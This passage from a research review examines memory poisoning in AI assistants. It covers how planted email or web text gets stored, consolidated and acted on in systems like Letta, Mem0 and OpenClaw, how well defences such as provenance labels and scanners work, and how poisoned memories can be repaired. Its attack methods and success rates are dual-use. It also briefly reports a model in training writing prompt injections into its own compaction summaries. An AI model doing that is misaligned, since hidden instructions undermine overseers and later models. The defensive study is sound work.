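Four of the systems stored the planted text in at least about 98% of series, so their processing removed almost nothing at this stage. Mem0 was the exception, probably because it extracts short facts and discards the rest of the session. But this filtering helped only at the storage stage. Dividing the second column by the first suggests that when Mem0 did store the text, it supplied it in roughly 93% of later tasks.

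Graphiti did the reverse, nearly always storing the text but supplying it in only a third of later tasks. In one banking series the researchers inspected, the stored session contained the instruction word for word, but the facts Graphiti returned left it out. Planted content can therefore survive in one layer of memory but be missing from the layer supplied to the model.

Mem0's filter also depended on which model did the extracting. Mem0 stored the optimised text in 77% of series with GPT-5.6 Luna, 91% with DeepSeek V4 Flash and 94% with GLM 5.3 Flash. A developer who switches models could therefore weaken the filter without changing the memory software.

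The increase for Letta, from 15.30% to 46.26% of later tasks, came mainly from the last stage of the attack. The share of affected tasks is the retrieval rate times the effect rate:

**plain text: 0.649 × 0.236 ≈ 0.153**

**optimised text: 0.722 × 0.641 ≈ 0.463**

The optimised text reached the model only slightly more often, and Letta stored it slightly less often (95.70%). But when it did reach the model, it was almost three times as likely to change what the assistant did.

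Optimisation also changed when the text had its effect. In all five systems, the plain version affected the session in which the assistant first read it more often than later ones, while the optimised version affected later tasks more often. In Letta, the optimised version's rates were 26% in the first session and 46% afterwards. This is consistent with the idea that models treat text from memory as more reliable. However, the optimisation rewarded only later effects, so the optimised text may instead have suited later tasks better.

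### Persistence and propagation

Planted content persists if the entry from the original session stays in memory and the software supplies it again. It can also propagate, or spread to other entries. For example, the assistant follows a planted instruction to send an email. The record of that session mentions the email, and the memory system saves this as a new entry, so the memory now contains both the instruction and an apparent precedent for following it.

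With the plain text, 77% of the Letta sessions that received planted content got only the original entry, 2% got only later copies, and 21% got both. With the optimised text, 46% got only the original and 53% got both. Copies also became more common after optimisation in the other systems.

Yang and colleagues suggest that several entries may make an instruction look like established practice. The reverse could also be true, since text that triggers more actions will produce more records of those actions. MemoryDojo leaves the supplied memories out of each session's record, so the copies must come from what the assistant said and did. Kaneko and colleagues found the same feedback loop when there was no attacker.

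### Why Letta's result reversed

In the mixed series that began with an empty memory, Letta was the most affected of the five systems. In those that began with a full one, it was the only system with no affected tasks at all. These are its results in four conditions:

| Tasks | When the planted text arrived | Stored | Supplied in later tasks | Later tasks affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One area, optimised text | First session, empty memory | 95.70% | 72.21% | 46.26% |
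| One area, optimised text | Halfway through the series | 95.70% | 29.79% | 6.65% |
| Mixed | First session, empty memory | 96.77% | 55.66% | 14.29% |
| Mixed | After about 50 ordinary conversations | 95.97% | 7.94% | 0.00% |

The planted text kept affecting about 15% of tasks in Letta in series of up to 60 sessions, while its effect faded in the other four systems. This is probably because of Letta's core memory, a set of text blocks that the software supplies in every session. Letta also has an archive and a conversation history, but it has to search these. In one series that the researchers traced, the planted instruction entered a core block in the first session and was still the first item supplied before session 20.

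When memory was already full, Letta still stored the planted text almost every time, but rarely supplied it. The researchers suggest that existing memories influence what the background process promotes to core memory and how it summarises new material. In an empty memory, the planted instruction has little competition for a place in core memory. After 50 conversations, it may end up in the archive, where a search has to find it.

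But lower retrieval can't be the whole explanation. The model received some of the planted content in roughly 200 tasks (the 7.94%) and acted on it in none of them. When memory started empty, the model acted on the content in about a quarter of such cases. The search may have returned only fragments, or the model may have given less weight to text outside the core blocks.

This suggests that the first weeks may be the riskiest for an assistant like Hanne's. The standing memory file is nearly empty then, and any entry that gets in will be loaded in every later session. It also suggests that moving notes into always-loaded memory deserves more protection than moving them into an archive.

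The experiment does not prove that a full memory is safe. It tested one model and one kind of history, ordinary chats unrelated to the later tasks. The planted text had no effect in any of the 124 runs, but these were built from only 31 task series, so the true rate could be several per cent. The optimisation also used practice runs that started with an empty memory, and an attack tuned for a full one might do better. The other four systems were still vulnerable when full. Memora's planted text affected only 5% of later tasks, but 45% of runs contained at least one affected task.

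It also does not prove that core memory caused the difference. Letta was the only system with an always-supplied layer, but it differs from the others in many other ways. A proper test would run Letta with and without its core blocks. OpenClaw's nightly run also works differently. It promotes notes according to how often searches have found them, so a long MEMORY.md would keep a planted note out only through the limit on the file's size.

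### How true records can form a harmful memory

In the attacks described so far, the attacker plants something false. *MemForm* (Pan, Shao and colleagues, October 2026) shows that a memory can become harmful even if every record behind it is true.

Suppose Hanne's assistant has nine notes about how she delivers drafts. Four are about tourist brochures, which she sent by email. The other five are about unpublished novels, which she uploads to a secure site because her contracts require it. If consolidation keeps only the four brochure notes, the assistant may conclude that Hanne delivers drafts by email and send a confidential manuscript that way.

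MemForm has 1,016 cases, each with a clean and a poisoned version. In most cases, a model distilled a few experiences into a memory of at most 120 words, then used this memory to answer a question without access to the original experiences. The researchers changed one thing at a time: the finished memory, the evidence behind it, the range of situations the evidence came from, the selection of records, or their order.

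Six models took part. On multiple-choice questions, Claude Sonnet 5 was the least affected by every change and Gemini 3.7 Flash the most affected:

| What changed | Poisoned version | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | The researchers wrote the bad memory directly | 20.4% | 90.6% |
| Evidence | Typically 3 of 4 records were forged | 19.1% | 78.5% |
| Scope | 6 true records made a narrow rule look general | 46.9% | 71.3% |
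| Selection | 4 true records, chosen from the same 9 | 52.4% | 84.3% |
| Order | The same 6 true records in a different order | 37.1% | 95.1% |

The percentages include only questions the model answered correctly both with no memory and with the clean memory, so they measure how often the poisoned memory turned a right answer into the attacker's preferred one. All six models had higher average rates when they answered in their own words.

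True records misled Claude more often than forged ones did. The five tests used different cases, so their results can't be strictly ranked, but a model that resists false content well may still draw a bad rule from genuine experiences. Labels showing where each record came from would not reveal the problem, because every label would be correct.

A memory like this can be hard to notice. In the scope test, DeepSeek V4 Flash still correctly answered 99.4% of questions about situations like those in its records, but only 26.7% of questions about other situations. So Hanne could watch her assistant deliver brochures for months without seeing anything wrong. In the selection test, giving the same model all nine records instead of the misleading four raised its accuracy from 28.8% to 96.2%. Part of that gain may come simply from having more evidence.

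The effect of order depended almost entirely on how the model updated its memory. The researchers compared four methods on the same cases:

| How the model updated its memory | DeepSeek V4 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Merged one record at a time | 53.7% | 33.5% |
| Rewrote the whole memory after each record | 52.3% | 14.2% |
| Gave recent records more weight | 99.3% | 58.0% |
| Read all the records together | 0.0% | 1.7% |

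A model that updates its memory one record at a time can give the last record too much influence. Reading all the records together lets it compare conflicting ones before settling on a rule. This favours nightly consolidation over an update after every conversation, as did the results for larger batches in the tests with no attacker. But a nightly run compares only the notes it reads that night, and it starts from a memory shaped by earlier runs, so order could still matter across nights.

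Some memory systems avoid the order problem because they don't consolidate. In one that stored each experience separately and only searched them, changing the order made no difference in any of 209 cases, but forged records still changed the answer in 50.2% of eligible cases.

Pan and colleagues do not claim to measure how often such attacks would succeed in real products. They chose and ordered the records themselves. In a further test, they produced the same selections and orders by controlling when outside events finished, but assumed complete control over the timing. A stranger who sends Hanne an email has much less influence. In OpenClaw, her own questions largely determine what gets promoted, so an accident of this kind seems more plausible than an attack.

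### The missing test of a nightly run

No published study appears to have tested a current product's scheduled consolidation all the way from outside text to a changed response in a later session. The heartbeat study by Zhang and colleagues comes closest, but it used the January version of OpenClaw and did not include scheduled consolidation.

*Stateful Agent Backdoors* (2026) used the official OpenClaw software with MEMORY.md in the model's context, but switched off background tasks and additional memory mechanisms. *ZoneClaw* (2026) analyzes selective promotion in assistants built like OpenClaw, so it may cover part of the consolidation process. MemoryDojo ran Letta's background processing, but did so after every task and in a research setup. Commercial products are harder to study because, as Pulipaka and colleagues point out, outsiders can observe only parts of their memory systems.

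The share of planted notes that OpenClaw's nightly run promotes is unknown. It could be very low, because of the filter on outside content and the promotion gates. It could be much higher for a planted note that the assistant wrote in its own words, on a subject Hanne often asks about. A realistic test would therefore need to run for several days, with a user who keeps asking questions.

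## Which defences work before a memory is written?

Developers can try to stop a planted claim from reaching Hanne's memory file when the assistant reads the outside text, during consolidation, or when a person or program approves the write. Acting early helps because the software can still identify the text as coming from an email or a web page, but a plausible false claim looks like any other sentence at that point.

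### Telling the assistant not to save outside text

The cheapest defence is an instruction. Pulipaka and colleagues tested four versions on assistants that write their own memories:

- **Plain instructions:** the system prompt tells the assistant not to form memories because outside text asks for them.
- **Optimised instructions:** a program rewrites those instructions repeatedly, testing them against attacks.
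- **Marking:** the software puts tags around outside text to label it untrusted, and adds a strict reminder not to save memories from it.
- **Marking with plain instructions.**

The researchers then repeated their search for attack text with access to the defended prompt, so that they could adapt the attack to it. Each cell in the table gives the write rate under the original attack, followed by the rate under the adapted one. The figures are for the behaviour goals, which are false memories about the user.

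| Write rate (%) | No defence | Plain instructions | Optimised instructions | Marking | Marking with plain instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0 under both | 0 under both | 0 under both |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0 under both | 0 under both | 0 under both | 0.0 / 0.2 |
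| Kimi K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

A developer who tests a defence on one model learns little about how well it will work on another. Adding a sentence to the system prompt was enough to protect Gemini but did almost nothing for GPT-5.4, while marking worked well for Kimi and badly for DeepSeek. Optimised instructions worked very well on every model against the original attack, but when the attack was adapted, Kimi's write rate rose from 6.2% to 64.6%.

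The adapted attack was sometimes weaker than the original, presumably because the search did not always find better text. A real attacker can use whichever works better, so the higher of the two write rates is the fairer measure. With the best defence for each model, that rate would be at most 3.4% in five models and 25.2% in DeepSeek. These figures somewhat overstate how well the defences work, because they depend on choosing the best one in hindsight. However, the combined defence used marking with the plain instructions, and marking with the optimised instructions might do better.

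Results for the action goals were similar. The adapted attack raised Kimi's rate under optimised instructions from 2.5% to 37.5%, and the combined defence still let DeepSeek store 28.0% under the original attack.

Both sets of instructions seem to interfere little with normal use, since every model still saved memories reliably when the user asked directly. It is less clear whether the assistant would save a delivery address from a client's email if Hanne asked it to. An assistant told to save nothing from outside text might refuse, and she would have to type the address herself.

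Pulipaka and colleagues did not test these defences on a separate memory manager, which has its own prompt. What the assistant saves in ordinary use may matter as much. Dash and colleagues recommend a narrow policy on what the assistant may store, and point to OpenClaw's write rates, which are lower than Hermes's. The two products differ in other ways too, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the policy.

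### Scanning documents for attacks

A scanner checks a document before the assistant reads it and removes any passage that seems designed to change memory. Pulipaka and colleagues got their best results with the open model Gemma-4-26B, which scored above 0.96 at locating planted passages.

They also trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the internal activity of models reading the documents. After training on only 125 documents, a probe ranked a poisoned document above a clean one more than 95% of the time. Probes trained on one model did no better than chance on another (48% to 54%) until the researchers aligned the two models' internal representations, which raised the figure to between 74% and 85%. A probe also needs access to the model's internals, which users of a commercial app don't have.

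The planted passages in those tests were all attempts to make the assistant save something. Dash and colleagues included attacks without any such instruction, and existing detectors did much worse:

| Detector | Attacks caught | Harmless texts flagged | Attacks caught after adaptation | Harmless texts flagged after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.3% | 0.3% | 47.7% | 5.3% |
| DataFilter | 23.0% | 53.3% | – | – |
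| CommandSans | 52.3% | 45.0% | 61.0% | 8.7% |
| PromptArmor | 67.7% | 1.0% | 61.6% | 2.7% |

PromptArmor, the best of the detectors, caught 84% of attacks with recognisable patterns but only 42.5% of those without. Adapting the detectors to memory poisoning helped two of them catch more attacks but made PromptArmor slightly worse.

When attacks are rare, even a scanner with a low false alarm rate can raise far more false alarms than real ones. Suppose one document in 1,000 is poisoned (an invented figure) and Hanne's assistant reads 100,000 documents. At PromptArmor's original rates, the scanner would catch about 68 of the 100 attacks and raise 999 false alarms, or roughly 15 for each attack it catches. If the scanner deletes everything it flags, Hanne loses 999 harmless passages, and if it asks her about each one instead, she will soon stop reading the warnings.

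Scanners should check the original document before a model summarises it, because scanning becomes harder afterwards. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, found that summaries of hostile conversations could score below the usual thresholds of toxicity detectors and still make later output more toxic than neutral summaries did. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, had models score stored memories for maliciousness and tried every level of strictness. The setting that allowed all legitimate actions also allowed 25.9% of attacks with a disguised origin. A stricter setting reduced that to 3.7% but blocked two-thirds of the legitimate actions.

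### Removing outside text before consolidation

OpenClaw's nightly run filters text by its origin, so it doesn't depend on spotting an attack. OpenClaw's *Provenance* describes how the software labels each indexed piece of text as owner, agent (the assistant itself), untrusted or system, and never uses "owner" as the default. Code removes every candidate labelled untrusted or system before the model is asked to consolidate anything, so the model doesn't see them.

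OpenClaw's *Dreaming* calls this "a structural taint gate, not a score penalty". The difference matters because a high score can offset a penalty. If OpenClaw instead subtracted 0.20 from the promotion score of outside text, a candidate with perfect values on all six signals would still score 0.80 and pass the threshold of 0.75. Three of those signals measure repetition, so a stranger could raise the score by getting the same claim into many emails that Hanne asks about. A penalty large enough to stop every such candidate would have the same effect as the gate.

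A hard rule can also block useful information. If a publisher's email contains its new invoicing address, OpenClaw won't promote that text however often Hanne needs it. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes the same trade-off in a study by Karunanidhi, where stronger penalties restored accuracy but could also exclude true evidence from untrusted sources. A wrong label also matters more under a hard rule, because nothing else in the rule limits the damage.

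OpenClaw's automatic process also excludes the transcripts of heartbeats, scheduled jobs and subagents (helper sessions that the assistant starts for part of a task), as well as sessions whose type it can't identify. As a result, the nightly run misses any useful workaround that appears only in a scheduled job. The exclusion also doesn't cover outside text in ordinary conversations or direct writes to MEMORY.md.

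### A test with one email

Suppose a stranger writes to Hanne that her publisher has a new billing address. She asks her assistant for a summary, and it replies, "The publisher has a new billing address." An attacker could well plant a false memory this way. *Trojan Hippo* (Das, Piet and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack in which a single crafted email plants a memory that stays dormant until the user discusses a sensitive subject such as money.

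The email is outside content, but the assistant wrote the summary, in reply to a request from the owner. Its label depends on the mail tool. Some tools declare that their results come from the network. According to OpenClaw, everything the assistant writes after such a result counts as untrusted until the user's next message. Web fetches, browser reads and searches make this declaration. Reading a local file does not, and text based on the file gets the label "agent", which passes the gate. Email is not among OpenClaw's examples of either kind, so both outcomes are possible:

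| What happens | Likely label on the claim | Result at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| The mail tool declares a network source, and the assistant summarises the email | Untrusted | Removed |
| The mail tool declares nothing, and the assistant summarises the email | Agent | Passes |
| Hanne asks a follow-up question, and the assistant repeats the claim from the conversation | Agent | Passes |
| Hanne repeats the claim in her own words | Owner | Passes |

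So the label is still there after one careful summary, but it may be lost at the next question. The claim would still have to pass the promotion gates, but Hanne might well look up a billing address often enough for it to pass.

This improves on the behaviour described in an earlier version of OpenClaw's documentation, when the software did not track where content came from within a turn, so the assistant's summary of a web page took the label of whoever had sent the request. Keeping the untrusted label until the session ends would close the third route in the table, but it would also mark everything the assistant said that afternoon as untrusted, including its notes on Hanne's own decisions.

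Merging creates another difficulty because one entry can combine text from several sources. In an OpenClaw design plan, code tracks origins without involving the model and gives each merged entry all the origins of the entries it came from. Xu and colleagues propose a similar principle for consolidation in general, that a memory must not gain authority its source lacked.

### What a correct label can achieve

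*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on labels. The researchers built 350 pairs of conversations in which the same claim appears twice, once stated by the user and once coming only from a tool, a third party or the assistant. In a later task, the assistant is asked to act on the claim, which it is allowed to do only if the user stated it.

The researchers first had seven models consolidate the conversations under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from products such as Mem0 and Letta. When the user had not made the claim, consolidation dropped it in 74.0% of cases, kept it with its source in 8.2%, and turned it into something like a user's statement in 17.8%. Only one of the 49 combinations of model and instructions never made this last error, because it saved none of the claims. A low error rate may therefore mean only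 that the system discards a lot of information.

In a version where the model had to keep the claim, telling it to preserve the source reduced how often it misrepresented the source from 55.8% of cases to 9.9%.

Zhan and colleagues then gave models a finished memory and measured how often they acted on it. A useful defence should lower the middle column without lowering the last one:

| What the model received | Acted when it should not | Acted correctly when it was allowed |
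|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| The claim with its source in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| The claim with a general warning about memory | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| The claim with the least trusted label in the whole conversation | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| The claim with its correct label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| The claim with its source and its correct label | 2.7% | 53.9% |

Naming the source in a sentence had little effect. A separate label worked much better, as long as it was precise. Giving every memory the lowest label in the conversation stopped almost all actions, both good and bad, so there is reason to be careful about keeping Hanne's email label for a whole afternoon.

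In a complete test, one model found the message that supported each memory, and code then assigned the label from that message's role in the conversation. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 cases to none, while correct actions went from 139 to 140. The label depends on the source that established the claim, regardless of who repeated it last, so the assistant's summary of the stranger's email would count as outside content even after Hanne's next question. But the test used ordinary claims, so it doesn't show how well the labelling would work on text written to mislead the model.

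### A consolidator without tools

Because the model in OpenClaw's nightly run has no tools, the worst immediate result of a planted instruction is a bad decision about MEMORY.md.

That decision can still do harm later, when an assistant that does have tools reads the file. The model may accept a false billing address and retire the correct one as outdated, and the software will copy the false line. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (2026) shows that this kind of harm doesn't require an attacker. One model writes a memory from the history, and another acts on that memory without seeing the history. In one case, the first model recorded a spending permission as broader than it was, so the second could place a $6,000 order for refreshments that the real permission did not cover. The risk depends on how often a memory contains a false permission and how often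 the assistant then acts on it, and removing tools from the model that writes the memory changes neither rate.

A model that writes prose can leave instructions in it for the model that reads it next. OpenAI found a model in training that wrote prompt injections into its own compaction summaries, according to *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*. OpenClaw's consolidator has less opportunity to do this because it returns only decisions.

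### Asking the user

The assistant could also show Hanne each proposed memory and save it only if she agrees. She would easily catch a false statement about herself, such as a debt she doesn't have or a brand she never buys. Many of the false memories in *Hidden in Memory* were of this kind. She would be much less likely to catch the billing address, because she has no reason to know it is wrong. For claims like that, the approval request needs to show the source, so this defence depends on the same label as the others.

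Approval also takes attention. Suppose the assistant proposes ten memories a night and one in 500 is planted (both numbers are invented). Hanne would review proposals for an average of 50 nights before seeing a planted one, and by then she may be approving them without reading them. Attackers can also trick users into approving a memory, as companies tried to do with the "Summarize with AI" buttons.

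A system can ask the user for approval less often by waiting until a memory is about to trigger an important action, such as a payment. In Louck's design, for example, if outside text supplied the payee, the payment goes ahead only if two independent trusted sources (such as a company registry and the bank) confirm the payee or the user approves that exact payment. The approval works once and only for that payment, so an attacker can't reuse it or change the payee afterwards. *PerMIT* (Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also ties confirmations to an exact value and a particular tool, but warns that content can still be harmful after someone has honestly endorsed it.

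Requiring more sources shifts work to the user. In Louck's tests, an action with two trusted confirmations went ahead automatically when the rule required two, but needed the user's approval when the rule required three. A company may have a registry and a bank feed to check against, but Hanne probably doesn't, so she would have to confirm most such payments herself. Louck counts these requests but doesn't test whether a busy person would refuse the wrong ones.

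### Trust scores

A trust score requires no action from the user. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a shared memory in which each assistant or program that writes has a score between 0 and 1. Good behaviour, such as consistent writes, raises the score slightly, and contradictory or suspicious writes lower it by more. The software blocks further writes and deletions by any assistant or program whose score is below 0.3.

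In simulations with 200 operations per program, well-behaved programs ended at 0.945 and one that planted false content throughout ended at 0.048. A program that behaved well for 100 operations and then began planting false content fell to 0.249. That is low enough for the software to block it, but the attack comes first. In the paper's formula, each signal changes the score by

**δ / (1 + 0.01n)**

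where *δ* is the size of the signal and *n* is the number of earlier ones. A program that starts with full trust and loses 0.03 for each flagged write, the largest penalty listed, could make 27 such writes before its score fell below 0.3. An attacker may need only one.

The larger problem for Hanne is that the trust score applies to the program that writes a memory, whatever the source of the content. Her only assistant behaves well, so a claim it saves from a stranger's email gets the assistant's high score. If that score fell far enough to block the claim, the assistant could not save her real preferences either. Trust scores suit a memory that many programs share, where one may be hostile.

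### Lineage and origin

A lineage record shows which earlier items a memory came from. In *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), a memory derived from an untrusted item is also treated as untrusted, and the software refuses sensitive actions that depend on untrusted memories. It wrongly refused no actions in a small set of ordinary tasks, but those tasks were easy because none combined trusted and untrusted sources in the same sensitive action. A harder example is a genuine bill next to a note with a false recipient. A simple rule blocks the whole payment, while a rule that checks the recipient and the amount separately can pay the bill using only the details on the bill itself.

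Lineage fails if the record of descent is lost. Louck tested three ways an outside claim can lose its apparent origin: the assistant summarises it, a trusted tool repeats it, or several planted copies seem to confirm each other. The table gives averages for eight models, with the three disguises combined:

| Defence | Direct attack succeeds | Disguised attack succeeds | Unconfirmed legitimate action runs without asking |
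|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | 100% |
| Trust score for content | 0% | 68% | 100% |
| Lineage | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Label fixed to the original source | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All four allowed every legitimate action that had proper confirmation. The last column shows the cost to the user, since lineage and fixed labels turn all unconfirmed actions into requests for approval. (Louck also tested a defence designed for single sessions, which did no better than none. *PerMIT* points out that this version treated everything from memory as trusted, so other versions might do better.)

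Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise a memory's label by transforming it without anyone's consent:

**D(τ(x)) > D(x)**

Here *x* is the original item, *τ* is the transformation and *D* is the label the defence assigns. OpenClaw's labels are malleable in this sense when the mail tool declares nothing, because summarising an item changes its label from "untrusted" to "agent". In Louck's design, anything derived from untrusted text stays untrusted until someone trusted endorses it.

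Fixed labels also survived consolidation. When Mem0 rewrote the stored text, attacks succeeded in 50% of 96 cases without the defence and in none with it. The assistant completed 95 of the 96 legitimate actions either way. The defence worked because the labels were in a separate record that Mem0 could not change.

As Louck states, the zeros depend on the software assigning the right label when the text first arrives. The email test shows how easily a real product can miss a label. The defence also covers only important actions, such as payments and changes to settings. A false memory can still influence what the assistant tells Hanne, and this kind of bias remained high under every defence Louck tested.

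### Separate stores and expiry dates

OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes memory poisoning, as ASI06, in its top ten risks for AI agents. In OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a co-lead of that entry says the core issue is that an agent carries untrusted input forward. *OWASP ASI06*, by the security company PointGuard AI, recommends several of the defences above, as well as keeping each user's memories in a separate store and letting unverified entries expire.

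The survey by Lin, Hao and colleagues supports separating memory where people share a system. It cites a study in which one user's memories leaked to another through a common store, and dividing the store was enough to block that path. Hanne is the only user of her assistant, but she could separate its memory by task. If the job that reads a forum had its own memory, a false claim from the forum could mislead that job but would not reach the assistant that handles her invoices. She would have to copy useful findings from one memory to the other herself.

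Expiry limits how long an unverified claim can do harm, and it requires no action from the user. It works less well if each use of a memory renews its expiry date. According to the survey, keeping memories because they are recent or often used can preserve planted ones and discard legitimate ones. For example, a false billing address that Hanne's assistant consults every month would never expire, while a rarely used note about her walnut allergy might.

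None of these defences deals well with harm that comes from a combination of memories. Gao and colleagues found that checks made when a record is written can often stop it if it is harmful by itself. These checks miss records that do harm only in combination, or only in particular situations, because each record looks harmless when it is checked.

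## How can a bad memory be found and undone?

Two weeks after the stranger's email, Hanne's publisher tells her that two invoices never arrived. Her assistant sent both to the false billing address, which is now in MEMORY.md. She can quickly delete that line, but the address is also in the transcript of the conversation about the email, a daily note, the search index, and the notes the assistant made when it sent the invoices. The email itself is still in her inbox. A later nightly run may promote the address to MEMORY.md again from one of these copies. Editing the memory also can't recall the invoices already sent.

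### Copies that outlive the original

*Forget the Lineage* (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026) measures how much survives when someone deletes only the original message. The researchers inserted 71 invented secrets, such as a door code, into long conversations and had a model summarize each session and record facts from it. After they deleted the messages, anyone with all the stored files could still recover 70 of the secrets, at least in part. Some of the recovered text was in the database, marked as deleted but not overwritten. Destroying a separate encryption key for each deleted message made that text unreadable, but 67 secrets were still recoverable because the model had copied them into its summaries and facts.

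The assistant may also keep using such copies. In *MEMOREPAIR*, Zhao, Dai and colleagues (2026) deleted, corrected or invalidated an item and checked what six memory systems, including Mem0 and A-MEM, did with everything based on it. Between 69.8% and 94.3% of the affected items stayed in use.

Asking the assistant to forget something rarely works either. In *Can Agents Forget When Asked?*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) put 135 requests to forget into simulated conversations and tested six memory systems. No system fully satisfied more than two of the requests (1.5%). The standard was strict. A request failed if the system gave one wrong answer about an unrelated fact, or if one attempt to extract the forgotten fact succeeded. But results on less strict measures were poor too. With GPT-5.6 Luna, Mem0 passed only 8.5% of the direct questions about forgotten facts. Most of the systems either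 had no way to delete during a conversation or stored the request as another message.

Replacing a fact worked better than removing one. With the two stronger models, every system gave the new value at least 61.9% of the time. But the old value usually remained in memory and reappeared when the systems were pressed.

### MemSecBench

The most complete test of repair dates from July 2026. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MemSecBench*, built 310 linked cases from 48 settings in programming and science, daily life and office work. Each case follows one harmful memory through three stages:

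1. **Write:** the assistant does an ordinary task and meets the harmful content in a user message, a file, a tool or outside material.
2. **Execute:** if the content is now in memory, the assistant gets a later task that it could affect.
3. **Forget:** starting from an identical copy of the poisoned memory, the assistant gets an instruction to repair it.

In one case, a handover file for a community event contains advice to give a partner organisation the names and roles of adult volunteers without asking the volunteers again. The local rules require fresh confirmation from each person. In every case, the assistant receives the same instruction to compare its memory with the authoritative files, delete or correct only what is unsafe, and keep the rest. The instruction doesn't identify the harmful entry.

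The researchers ran every case in 24 configurations, which combined OpenClaw or Hermes with one of four memory systems and one of three models. On average, the harmful content reached memory in 84.2% of cases and went on to cause the intended harm in 50.3%. These are the average repair results for the cases where it had reached memory (the last row follows from the others):

| Result of the repair | Share of poisoned cases |
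|---|---|
| Harmful memory gone, all harmless ones kept | 56.1% |
| Harmful memory gone, at least one harmless one lost | 30.2% |
| Harmful memory still there, all harmless ones kept | 6.4% |
| Harmful memory still there, at least one harmless one lost | 7.3% |

The assistants therefore left the harmful memory in place in 13.7% of cases and lost something harmless in 37.5%. The second figure includes cases where an assistant lost only one useful entry out of many. Still, checking only whether the harmful memory is gone would make a repair look far better than it is.

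The averages hide very large differences. This table shows how often each configuration removed the harmful memory and kept everything else:

| Assistant and memory system | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | MiniMax-M3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw, own files | 46.3% | 70.2% | 87.5% |
| OpenClaw, Mem0 | 35.1% | 65.2% | 86.0% |
| OpenClaw, Mem0 with linked entities | 38.8% | 55.7% | 86.7% |
| OpenClaw, A-MEM | 87.6% | 89.4% | 93.3% |
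| Hermes, own files | 37.1% | 47.3% | 51.2% |
| Hermes, Mem0 | 31.8% | 60.0% | 62.0% |
| Hermes, Mem0 with linked entities | 32.2% | 55.2% | 35.0% |
| Hermes, A-MEM | 21.2% | 48.9% | 24.0% |

A-MEM had the best results in OpenClaw and, with two of the three models, the worst in Hermes. The two assistants connect to A-MEM differently, but the study did not isolate the cause of the gap. An assistant can also become much better at recovering from attacks without becoming much better at resisting them. When OpenClaw with DeepSeek switched from its own files to A-MEM, the share of successful repairs rose from 46.3% to 87.6%, while the share of completed attacks fell only from 59.0% to 56.5%.

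Hanne's problem is harder than these cases in some ways. The assistants in these cases had reliable files to compare with, and they repaired the memory straight after the poisoning, before weeks of further notes could build on it. No model rewrote OpenClaw's own memory in the test, so the results don't show whether a later consolidation would restore a removed claim. Chen and colleagues checked only the contents of the memory, not inaccessible caches. Each configuration ran each case once, and about 91% of the judging model's labels matched those of human annotators.

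### What the owner can see and reverse

| | OpenClaw, November 2026 | ChatGPT, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the memory | Full file | Summary that may omit details |
| Where a memory came from | Reference to a line in a daily note | "Sources" below some responses, possibly incomplete |
| What changed | Counts and short highlights in DREAMS.md | Version history for saved memories, on some plans |
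| Removing a source and what came from it | One command, for whole sessions | The user deletes each copy separately |
| Preventing its return | Later runs skip forgotten sessions | The user has to remove every source |

OpenAI says that "Don't mention this again" leaves the original source in place. To remove a saved memory completely, users have to delete it and the chat where it first came up, then check the memory summary, archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. OpenAI may keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Users can also delete everything in the summary and turn memory off, but their past chats remain. If they turn memory on again, ChatGPT may relearn the same things from those chats. OpenAI's instructions don't make clear whether deleting one chat also removes everything that dreaming inferred from it.

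OpenClaw users can undo a bad memory with the command `openclaw memory forget`. Until August 2026 it could not have worked reliably, because a single consolidation run could lose the connection between an entry and the sessions it came from, according to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance plan*. The software now records that connection in a database and keeps it through every merge. According to OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion*, the command removes promoted entries from the selected sessions, waiting candidates, search index records, matching text in saved earlier versions of the file, and lines that quote the sessions exactly. It also marks the sessions as forgotten, so consolidation, backfills and indexing skip them from then on.

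OpenClaw's rollback commands remove candidates and diary entries that came from a backfill of old notes or conversations. OpenClaw does not offer them as a way to restore an earlier MEMORY.md.

### One repair from start to finish

Hanne opens MEMORY.md and finds the address. She looked only because the invoices went missing, and a false preference might never cause such a noticeable problem. The address could instead have been in a daily note or a merged entry about the publisher. In that case, the highlights in DREAMS.md might show that a new address had replaced an old one.

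She can follow the entry's source reference to a daily note, and the note's date to the transcript in which the assistant summarised the email. If the assistant had written the line straight into MEMORY.md, the entry would have no source reference, only a record of the session that last wrote to the file. Guessing the source from similar wording is unreliable. When Ameur and colleagues linked each memory to the three most similar items the model had read, and followed those links to delete secrets, 13 of the 71 were still partly exposed.

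Before she changes anything, Hanne types `/dreaming off` so that the three o'clock consolidation doesn't start from half-repaired files. The command stops only consolidation, so OpenClaw also recommends pausing the assistant's own edits during a sensitive cleanup.

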